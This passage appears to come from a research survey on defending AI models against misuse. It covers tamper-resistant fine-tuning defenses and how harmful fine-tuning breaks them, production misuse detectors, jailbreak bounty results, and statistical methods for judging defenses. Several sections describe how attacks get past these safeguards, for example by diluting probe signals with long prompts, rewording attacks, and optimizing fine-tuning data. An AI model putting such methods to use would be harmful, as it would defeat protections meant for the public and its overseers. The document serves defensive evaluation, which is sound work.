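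The experiment closest to a developer's actual position tested a defense called CONDNUM on an image classifier. The forbidden tasks, such as recognizing a car's model from a photograph, were harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities. The defender knew only the class names and generated pictures of the classes with an image model, FLUX.2, while the attacker trained on real photographs. The table compares this defender with one who had the real photographs, and also gives the classifier's accuracy, in percent, at the end of the attack.

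| Task | SGR, real defense data | SGR, synthetic defense data | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, real defense data | Accuracy, synthetic defense data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 20.99 | 6.71 | 32.95 | 28.08 | 33.04 |
| Flowers-102 | 5.61 | −4.98 | 78.11 | 78.73 | 79.91 |
| VMMRdb-196 (vehicles) | 35.58 | 6.45 | 14.70 | 10.81 | 15.31 |

The accuracy columns are more discouraging than the ratios. Li and colleagues average the ratio over five points during the attack, so slowing the attacker early on improves a defense's score. By the end, every model immunized on synthetic pictures was at least as accurate as the undefended one, so the defense had only briefly delayed the attacker on the two vehicle tasks.

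But the size of the drop probably overstates the effect of synthetic data, because the defender with real photographs had the attacker's own training set, which no defender has in practice. Testing a third defender with different real photographs of the same cars would separate the loss caused by using synthetic images from the loss caused by not having the attacker's exact images. The attack was also much more limited than ordinary fine-tuning, because it trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen network.

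In their tests on language models, Li and colleagues split one safety benchmark, SG-Bench, into examples for building the CLAMP defense, examples for attacking it and prompts for testing, so the plain attack was in-distribution. After that attack, three small defended models gave harmful answers to between 0.56% and 4.81% of the test prompts. When the attacker added text optimized against the released model to each training request, the rate rose to between 59.84% and 82.34%. The optimized text also made harmful fine-tuning much more effective on undefended models. These results show what a capable attacker can do with open weights, but the study didn't attack these models with a second natural dataset, so it doesn't show whether CLAMP would hold up against harmful data from another source that wasn't optimized against the model.

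### Two defenses that partly carried over

BECON, the defense in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, is the main counterexample to these failures. It is a look-ahead defense that tries to make the harmful loss flat around the released weights. It computes g, the gradient of L_h on the defender's harmful examples, and takes one simulated step of length ρ:

θ′ = θ − ρ·g / ‖g‖

The main penalty is the resulting fall in harmful loss, L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′). For a small step this is about ρ‖g‖, so minimizing it flattens the loss by shrinking the gradient an attacker would follow. Two curvature terms make the loss curve much more sharply in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent. The flattening penalty matters more. In one test, the harmful score after the attack was 23.94% with ordinary safety training, 20.13% with the curvature terms added, 10.40% with the flattening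 penalty added, and 3.72% with both.

All these terms concern the defender's examples. If an attacker takes a small gradient descent step of size η on other data, the loss on that data falls by about η‖g_att‖², where g_att is the gradient of that loss. BECON's training does not directly limit g_att, so the protection carries over only if the gradients of different harmful datasets point in similar directions.

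The PureBad-100 attack described earlier suggests that defenses sometimes hold up against unfamiliar harmful data. The harmful score was 2.73 with BECON and 15.79 without it. In the main test on the same sentiment task, which used Llama-2-7B and familiar data from BeaverTails, the scores were 11.16 and 36.29. Both scores were lower on PureBad-100, so that attack was probably weaker. Relative to the baseline, BECON reduced the harmful score by 83% on PureBad-100 and 69% on BeaverTails, so there is no sign that the change of dataset made it less effective.

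A test of three attack datasets on one defense gives a fuller picture. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, another look-ahead method, which simulates a longer attack than most:

1. Train a copy of the model on harmful BeaverTails examples for 300 steps.
2. Record the total change in its weights, δ.
3. Train the original model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers both as it is and with δ added to its weights.
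4. Repeat from the new weights, 15 times in all.

The loss in the third step is

L = α·L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α)·L_safe(θ)

where L_safe is the loss on safe answers to harmful prompts and α is 0.5. Reusing δ for 1,000 steps makes the long simulated attack affordable, at some cost in protection. Attack success on AdvBench was 8.8% when the researchers refreshed δ every 200 steps and 18.2% when they refreshed it every 1,000.

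The table shows attack success rates (%) for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model after attacks with each dataset. "Ordinary" means ordinary safety training.

| Attack data | AdvBench, ordinary | AdvBench, PATCHER | BeaverTails, ordinary | BeaverTails, PATCHER | HEx-PHI, ordinary | HEx-PHI, PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0 | 18.2 | 38.8 | 18.1 | 58.6 | 26.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 | 37.1 | 29.8 | 18.8 | 66.6 | 47.8 |
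| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 | 71.4 | 25.2 | 15.7 | 71.1 | 57.3 |

PATCHER did better than ordinary training in all nine comparisons, so some protection survived every change of attack data, but the amount varied widely. On AdvBench prompts, the attack success rate was 38 points lower with PATCHER than with ordinary training after the BeaverTails attack, 33 points lower after PKU-SafeRLHF and only 5 points lower after Toxic-DPO. PKU-SafeRLHF is a mild shift from BeaverTails, since the two datasets share a lead author. The loss against Toxic-DPO is large even allowing for that dataset's strength, because switching from BeaverTails to Toxic-DPO raised the attack success rate on AdvBench by 53 points for PATCHER and 20 points for ordinary training.

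The attacks in these studies differ too much for a simple ranking of the defenses. BECON's main test trained small add-on modules (LoRA) on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful. PATCHER's default attack also used 200 harmful examples, along with 800 math problems, but it changed all the weights and ran for 2,000 steps, using each example eight times. The HEx-PHI attack that broke RepNoise used only harmful examples. Harmless examples dilute an attack because much of each update goes toward learning the ordinary task. On a company's fine-tuning service, mixing can still help the attacker because data screening is less likely to catch harmful content among ordinary examples.

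BECON's success with PureBad-100 is therefore most relevant to a company that runs the training itself and expects a minority of the data to be harmful. BECON's developers warn that its protection for open-weight models may weaken when the attacker's harmful behaviors differ substantially from those in the proxy data.

Resemblance between datasets doesn't always help the defender. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's safeguards were weaker after fine-tuning when the fine-tuning data closely resembled its original safety-training data. One possible explanation is that similar data changes the same features that the safety training relied on. The finding concerns ordinary safety training, which isn't designed to resist retraining, so it doesn't contradict the RepNoise results.

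### Failure without a change of dataset

Zloczower and colleagues tested six defenses on four models without a shift in the harmful data. They used BeaverTails where a defense needed harmful examples, then attacked with 9,000 other harmful examples from the same dataset. They increased only the length of training, up to three passes over the data, at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1.

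That total includes rises of any size, the smallest only 0.022, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. The defenses made no practical difference on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

One combination did hold, with VAA keeping Zephyr-7B's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout. However, the defended model was already much less capable than the undefended one at release, averaging 42.5% accuracy on four standard tests compared with 66.4%. On Qwen3-8B, VAA kept the final harmfulness to 0.241 at the highest learning rate, while accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%. An attacker might have little use for a model with such low accuracy, so this counts as a partial success for the defender.

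Each run used one random seed. None of the six defenses follows the information-removal template, so these results don't cover RepNoise. The study of BECON tested RepNoise against an attack that used only harmful BeaverTails examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after different numbers of passes over the data.

| Passes over the data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
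| 5 | 42.63 | 13.02 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 50.64 | 16.31 | 3.43 |
| 20 | 54.51 | 15.74 | 27.47 |
| 50 | 55.08 | 43.35 | 50.21 |
| 100 | 54.94 | 55.79 | 52.50 |

All three defenses ended with nearly the same results, and which one performed best depended on when the attacker stopped fine-tuning. BECON's developers accept that it slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it. TAR's poor result warrants some caution because the developers of a rival method ran the test. The same caution applies to the PATCHER study, where attacks succeeded more often against TAR than against any other method, including ordinary safety training, in all nine comparisons.

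Qi, Wei and colleagues, who had no competing defense, also found TAR and RepNoise fragile when they re-ran the attacks on both. According to Zloczower and colleagues' summary, the original conclusions failed when they changed the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template or the data. RepNoise's developers had themselves found that, at the highest of their three main learning rates, the defense withstood three passes over the data with one random seed but failed after a single pass with another. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 models against nine attacks to make such comparisons less dependent on particular settings.

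Harmless data can also undo these defenses, like the retain set that largely restored the TAR model's biology knowledge. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned their defended model on Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5. The rating rose from 1.16 to 2.13 for the defended model and from 1.02 to 1.68 for the undefended one. A defense that targets one kind of harmful training may not protect against ordinary training that happens to weaken refusals.

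Data shift is only one of several ways to defeat a fine-tuning defense, and in Li and colleagues' image tests it did less damage than a higher learning rate. It may still matter a good deal because it can reduce the data and training an attack needs. Rosati and colleagues needed 10,000 BeaverTails examples, a high learning rate and about 1,250 updates to bring RepNoise to a harmfulness score of 0.74. With HEx-PHI, they reached the same score using 100 examples and about 50 updates at a much lower learning rate. Without results for an undefended model attacked with HEx-PHI, it is unclear how much of that reduction came from a gap in the defense and how much from HEx-PHI being more effective training data for any model.

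## Reports from deployed systems

Companies that run AI models can test a defense on data that academic researchers rarely have, including real users' harmless requests. They can also pay skilled people to attack it for weeks. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published detailed reports on detectors they built as defenses.

### Activation probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because security professionals ask many of the same questions as attackers. The table shows how the researchers used each kind of data.

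| Data | Training | Setting the threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless everyday requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless security questions | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless security conversations | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | yes | no | yes |
| Long attacks | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks with public jailbreaks applied | no | no | yes |
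| Short attacks rewritten by a language model | no | no | yes |

No prompt appears in more than one column, and the data differ somewhat between columns even in the rows marked "yes" throughout. The everyday requests in the training data include traffic from one Google product, while those in the other two columns include traffic from another. The requests used to set the threshold were unrelated to coding, while the test requests were all about coding.

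The researchers set thresholds on data separate from the test data to avoid tuning them to the test. They chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of the error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on everyday requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions.

The next table gives error rates in percent for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the request.

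| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 13.69 | 99.13 | 47.56 | 0.5 | 8.20 |
| Attention probe | 9.98 | 87.88 | 43.39 | 0.0 | 3.28 |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 9.40 | 1.34 | 35.50 | 1.17 | 4.92 |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.58 | 3.03 | 42.46 | 1.23 | 11.48 |
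| Attention probe, scored by its maximum | 8.35 | 0.0 | 3.94 | 43.97 | 70.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58 | 6.06 | 20.65 | 0.7 | 19.67 |

The mean linear probe computes a score for every token and averages them:

score = (1/n) × (sum of w·h_j over the n tokens)

The researchers made long attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code. A 50-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes about 0.006% of the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it still averages over the whole prompt, and it missed nearly as many long attacks as plain averaging did.

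Training on long inputs solved the problem at 22 times the training cost, largely because the internal states for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory. The rolling attention probe did almost as well when trained only on short inputs. It computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the signal. The difference between 1.34% and 3.03% would amount to only about seven prompts, since 436 long attacks were left after the researchers removed 1,711 that overlapped with the training data.

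Taking a maximum can cause false positives, because a long harmless prompt has many more tokens that the probe could score as suspicious. The version that scored each prompt by its most suspicious tokens flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. Another version caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

The rolling attention probe missed 42% of short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reworded, compared with 9% of ordinary short attacks. A separate check confirmed that the reworded attacks still drew harmful answers. The probe missed only 2.4% of attacks that used public jailbreaks, though these were also absent from its training data. The one probe that caught nearly all the reworded attacks also flagged 70% of harmless security conversations. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the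 defense.

The rolling attention probe also missed 26% of attacks that built up over several messages, perhaps because the training data contained only 41 such attacks, compared with 1,928 short ones.

When the probe passed the cases it was uncertain about, roughly 8% of requests, to a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either had alone, though the margins of error were wide.

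Google has since put probes based on this work into its public Gemini products. But the defender built all the attack sets in the study, using security experts, language models and published jailbreaks. Part of the harmless data came from real users, so the false alarm rates are probably a better guide to performance in deployment than the miss rates.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic built its constitutional classifiers mostly from synthetic proxy data, then paid outsiders to attack them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with a "constitution", a list of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and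 answers for each category. The researchers vary these examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, then use them to train one classifier for users' requests and another for the protected model's answers. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new data.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it, and 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months and submitted 113 reports. No jailbreak they reported got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Some did extract harmful information, although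 the researchers think many of the higher scores came from weaknesses in the automatic grading.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial chatbot, and a detector that strict will naturally stop many attacks.

A later version, designed to block information about chemical weapons, was much more practical. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. It blocked over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. But these attempts came from an automated set, and the paper reports no human test of this version. Its long human test was of the earlier version, which was too strict to deploy. The 95% may also be somewhat optimistic,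 because the researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, and the held-out attempts appear to be a subset of it.

A public demonstration in February 2025 partly filled this gap. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak.

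The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker could learn this only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged, whereas in deployment it could investigate suspicious accounts and update its defenses. But the demonstration lasted only one week, and a determined group could spend longer.

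### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, developed three newer designs. The first replaces the request classifier with one that also reads the answer in the context of the request. The second adds a less compute-intensive classifier that screens all traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges. The third, which they call production-grade, screens traffic with an activation probe and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

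Paid testers attacked each design. A method counted as a serious breach if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts | Serious breaches | Breaches per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
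| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production-grade system. They found one serious breach, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. The refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the classifiers ran on live traffic and recorded what they would have blocked, but did not affect users.

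These counts are too small to rank the newer designs. If the production-grade system were as easy to breach as the two-stage one, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious breaches on average. Assuming attempts are independent, there would be about a 48% chance of seeing one or none. Even if the system were no better than the older design, there would be a 12% chance of a result this good. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude, and the researchers changed the questions and payments partway through the series.

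Test results can depend more on who does the testing than on how many hours they spend. In the bounty program, no single jailbreak got detailed answers to all the questions from the two-stage system. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert testers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is a transfer gap between two groups of attackers, but its size can't be measured because the paper doesn't report how many attempts the experts made.

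The researchers also tested detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was not in the training data. Leaving out people in this way resembles leaving out a whole dataset, and it is useful because one person's attacks probably have a good deal in common. The best probe missed about 1.4% of these attacks, and combining it with a separate classifier reduced the rate further. But the attacks were all recorded before the test, so nobody was adapting to the new detectors.

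### Turning detected attacks into training data

A developer that notices a successful attack has a labeled example from the attacker's data, which learning theory suggests can be very useful. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a few such examples help. In their method, a language model turns each observed attack into many similar ones aimed at other harmful requests, and the developer retrains a guard model on these and harmless prompts.

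The researchers used six jailbreak strategies against three models guarded by Meta's Llama Guard 2. Retraining the guard in response to a single example of each strategy cut attack success by an average of 99.6% on new attacks of the same types, and by 93.6% on unseen variants of those strategies.

Most of the improvement came from the generated attacks. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded an average of 12% of the time when the guard trained only on the observed examples, repeated many times, and about 1.3% of the time when it also trained on a thousand generated attempts per strategy. A simpler method, which filtered out attacks using text-matching rules written by a language model, did well on attacks of the same type, but its performance dropped much more on the variants.

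All the variants modified strategies the guard had already seen, so the experiment doesn't test a completely new kind of attack. The training and test requests were different, but all came from AdvBench. The test of false refusals was easier still, because both the harmless training prompts and the prompts used to measure false refusals came from WildChat. The researchers suspect this shared source partly explains why false refusals hardly rose.

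Rapid response also allows the first few attacks to succeed. Peng and colleagues say it suits harms that require long use of a jailbroken model, because the developer has time to react, but may be inadequate if a single answer could do great damage. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic uses the approach in its stronger safeguards. They also show that attackers can make the defense less reliable by influencing the data it learns from.

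### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't rely on detectors like these, and refusals may not be enough either. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

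For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

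The version trained on the full data is a proper undefended baseline, which many of the academic studies lack. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed relative to that baseline, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept more than four-fifths of its improvement over Kimi K3.

The removal may have had so little effect because finding and exploiting a flaw depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which a company selling a coding model wants to improve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, including a lot of coding practice. Hazardous biology may be easier to filter because it depends more on specific facts, and O'Brien and colleagues also filtered the data before training their models from scratch. Moonshot's aim may also have been modest, since it said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models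 can do. DeepSeek reported that its open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test.

The scores are for the model as released, and an attacker with the weights could train it further on hacking material. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that outsiders have limited information about the method because Moonshot described it in a launch post rather than a technical report.

### Misuse that nobody records

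A company can count the requests its classifiers flag, but not the attacks they miss. The 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's production-grade system includes false alarms and any real attacks it caught, but not attacks that got through. If a detector catches 40 attacks in a month, its false negative rate would be 2% if it missed one attack and 91% if it missed 400. Real attackers have good reason to hide their successes, unlike bounty hunters, who are paid to report them.

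Checking a random sample of unflagged conversations helps only if missed attacks are fairly common. If one in 100,000 is a missed attack, a reviewer who reads 10,000 will most likely find none. Rapid response has the same problem, since it is trained only on attacks that somebody has noticed. Over time, its training data could represent the attackers who are easiest to catch.

Developers also choose what to publish, sometimes for good reasons. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method to keep the system secure. Kramár and colleagues give no figures for what the probes have caught or missed since Google deployed them. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and the research organization FAR.AI for attacking various versions of their system, but don't report each group's results separately. Anthropic did publish some unflattering results, including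 the prototype's 44% refusal rate and the universal jailbreak from the demonstration. A company whose classifiers failed badly in a private test would have less reason to publish the results, so the published record probably makes deployed defenses look better than they are.

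## How to measure the gap

A researcher can measure the transfer gap between two datasets fairly well with public models and modest computing power. Showing that the second dataset resembles a real attacker's is much harder, and no statistical method solves that problem.

### Setting up the comparison

The researcher first has to specify whether the attacker sends prompts or retrains the model, what they know about the defense, and how many attempts or training steps they can make. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A test that stops after 500 steps therefore measures the defense only against an attacker who makes little effort.

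The defense, including its detection threshold and system prompt, has to stay fixed because small differences in settings can produce a gap by themselves. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran the GCG attack on Llama-3.1-8B with several set-ups a careful researcher might choose. The attack success rate was 47% without a system prompt and 71% to 85% with one, depending on details such as the chat template and numerical precision.

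The test data should come from different people and a different source than the training data, because two datasets with different names can still be closely related. Hate-speech classifiers trained on Gab posts did well on Reddit posts and vice versa, with F1 scores above 80%, but *Generalizing Hate Speech Detection Using Multi-Task Learning* (2022) notes that both datasets came from the same paper. For some other pairs of datasets, classifiers transferred in only one direction.

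The attack used to test a defense should also be independent of the attack used to train it. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a defense trained against GCG, which searches for text that makes the model begin its answer with a set phrase such as "Sure, here". R2D2 holds up fairly well against other attacks that aim for the same phrases, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on them.

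Finally, the researcher should change one thing at a time, for example by translating the same requests, and then test the changes together.

### The undefended baseline

Suppose a model without the defense gives harmful answers to 80% of the proxy prompts and 40% of the attacker's. With the defense, it gives harmful answers to 8% and 28%. The simple transfer gap is 28 − 8 = 20 points, which sounds moderate. But the attacker's prompts were weaker to begin with, so the defense had less to do. Let M be the defended model and M₀ the undefended one. The protection on data D is

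P(D) = 1 − A(M, D) / A(M₀, D)

The defense reduces attack success by 90% on the proxy data (1 − 8/80) and by 30% on the attacker's data (1 − 28/40). The baseline-corrected gap, P(D_def) − P(D_att), is 60 percentage points.

A researcher who tests only the defended model can't tell this case from some very different ones. All three cases below have defended rates of 8% and 28%, so they have the same simple gap.

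| Undefended, proxy data | Undefended, attacker's data | Reduction, proxy data | Reduction, attacker's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 90% | 30% |
| 28% | 98% | 71% | 71% |
| 8% | 28% | 0% | 0% |

The defense transfers perfectly to a stronger attack in the second case and has never worked in the third. A simple gap of zero can also mislead. If the attacker writes in a language the model barely understands, the undefended rate might be 80% on the proxy data and 8% on the attacker's. If the defended rate is 8% on both, the simple gap is zero even though the defense has no effect on the attacker's data.

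The similarity gap ratio used for fine-tuning defenses follows the same logic. Medical statisticians call the fraction A(M, D) / A(M₀, D) the relative risk. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* explains that the fraction becomes zero or infinite when one group has no events. It is also very unstable when the undefended model fails only two or three times, so researchers should publish the four raw rates as well. They should also measure both models' false refusals.

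### Every training set against every test set

A researcher with several datasets can build one version of the defense from each and attack every version with every dataset. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues published enough test results for RepNoise to make a small table of these comparisons, because they also attacked an undefended model with both datasets. The figures below are reductions in the harm score, calculated from their results at the highest learning rate.

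| Data used to build the defense | Attack with toxic text | Attack with BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | 90% | 14% |
| BeaverTails | 4% | 85% |

The four cells average 48%, which is not close to the value in any of them. A developer who doesn't know what data the attacker will use needs to see the 4%.

Researchers who study online abuse have used such tables for years. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) tested eight classifiers on each of eight datasets. According to *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), F1 scores in this field most commonly drop by 20 to 40 points when a classifier is tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

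When building every version would take too many resources, leaving out one dataset at a time gives a single row of results. The average of that row is also a poor summary. When David and colleagues left out each of 29 datasets in turn, a probe's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30, compared with about 0.01 in ordinary cross-validation. Accuracy depended more on which dataset was left out than on the probe's design.

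However, the worst cell's result is partly due to chance. If 20 datasets all had a true attack success rate of 30% and the researcher drew 100 prompts from each, the highest measured rate would typically be about 39%. Rerunning the worst cell on fresh prompts from the same source shows how much of the result was chance.

### How many prompts are enough

Commonly used jailbreak datasets have only 100 to 500 prompts, according to Beyer and colleagues, and some studies use as few as 40. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

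Ratios need even more data. In the worked example, with 100 independent prompts in each cell, the 30% reduction on the attacker's data has a 95% interval from about −4% to 53%, so the defense might do nothing. With 500 prompts, the interval narrows to between 16% and 41%. (These figures treat the defended and undefended runs as separate samples. Using the same prompts for both usually helps.)

Even if no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate may be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n. With no successes in 100 attempts, the upper limit is about 3%, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a success. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety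 researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

The attempts have to be independent, so fifty rewordings of each of ten requests don't count as 500 attempts. AdvBench's 520 prompts would give a limit of 0.6% if they were all independent, but merging the near-duplicates raises it to 1.4%.

The limit also applies only to the kind of data the researcher sampled. After 3,000 failed attacks in English, the limit is 0.1% for similar English requests, but the researcher still has no limit for requests in Zulu. If only 30 of the 3,000 attacks were about malware, the limit for malware is about 10%.

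*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that anyone who reads "no events" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. In safety tests, that thoroughness depends mostly on the judge.

### When the judge is wrong

Most researchers use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many of these judges were themselves trained on proxy data, so they can have a transfer gap too. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found that the success rates they produced differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defense.

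*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges against 6,642 human labels, on answers from four models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance. This result probably understates their accuracy in ordinary use, because people labeled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out most plain refusals, and those are easy to classify. The labelers also counted an answer as harmful if the model complied, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work.

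*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports better results. In a sample deliberately weighted toward cases where judges disagreed, GPT-4o agreed with the human label on 103 of 132 clear-cut answers and Llama Guard on 102. Another 108 answers were too ambiguous or partial to count either way.

False positives matter most when an attacker gets many tries. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. Over 1,000 independent attempts, it would report at least one success 63% of the time against a model that never gave a harmful answer. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that samples many answers looked the most successful, but it came last once the researchers multiplied each success rate by the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. That correction doesn't account for harmful answers the judge missed. Adding judges didn't solve the problem,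 because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong verdict.

A fuller correction uses a sample of answers that people have also labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from medical testing:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers it passes. In one example, about 200 labeled answers were enough for a confidence interval less than 10 points wide.

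The correction still works when the test data differs from the labeled sample, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. A defense can easily change those rates by changing how the model writes. In the worked example, suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful answers everywhere and wrongly flags 5% of the undefended model's harmless answers. On the attacker's data, the defended model's refusals are oddly worded, and the judge wrongly flags 20% of them. The true rates are then 41% for the undefended model and 11% for the defended one, so the real reduction is 72% rather than 30%, and much of the measured gap came from the judge's errors.

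Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this kind with exam answers. The judge was much better at grading one model's biology answers than another's, so using the same correction for both produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better. A careful researcher would therefore label a separate sample for each cell of the table, which could mean several hundred labels even for a two-by-two comparison.

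### Leaks and renewable benchmarks

A public test set may stop being independent once somebody trains on it. Researchers can search open training data for exact and near copies of its examples, but most commercial training data is secret. One response is to keep making new tests.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues automated this in *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025). They started with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, ran existing jailbreak methods on them against four small open models to produce a large pool of attack prompts, and kept the 500 that worked on the most models. These prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average against ten other models, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench. A second version that shared no prompts with the first ranked the ten models almost the same way, with a rank correlation of 0.822, which corresponds to four of the 45 pairs of models changing places.

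New prompts of this kind help if a developer has trained on the old wording, but they help less if the developer has trained on the underlying requests, because both versions use the same 200 requests. The prompts are in English. Zhang and colleagues say the method doesn't replace red-teaming, in which people or programs search for weaknesses. The researchers chose the prompts because they had succeeded, so the jump from 18.4% to 81.8% isn't a transfer gap either. Measuring that gap would require running the same test on an undefended model.

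### Measuring the whole fine-tuning attack

Because the results for a fine-tuning defense depend on when the attacker stops training, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, test the model at regular intervals during the attack and combine the results into a tamper resistance integral:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt

Here t is the training step and T is the last one. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Because the score multiplies the two at every step, a model can't score well by being safe at one point and useful at another. A defense that holds for 400 steps also scores higher than one that fails at step 50, even if both models end up equally harmful. The published scores appear to be averages over the attack, since they all fall between 0 and 1.

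Dahlgren and Muhamed tested 11 models for 500 steps each. The model with the TAR defense averaged 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for capability, which gave it the lowest TRI (0.145 in their table and 0.161 in their text). It would have looked excellent if they had tested only safety.

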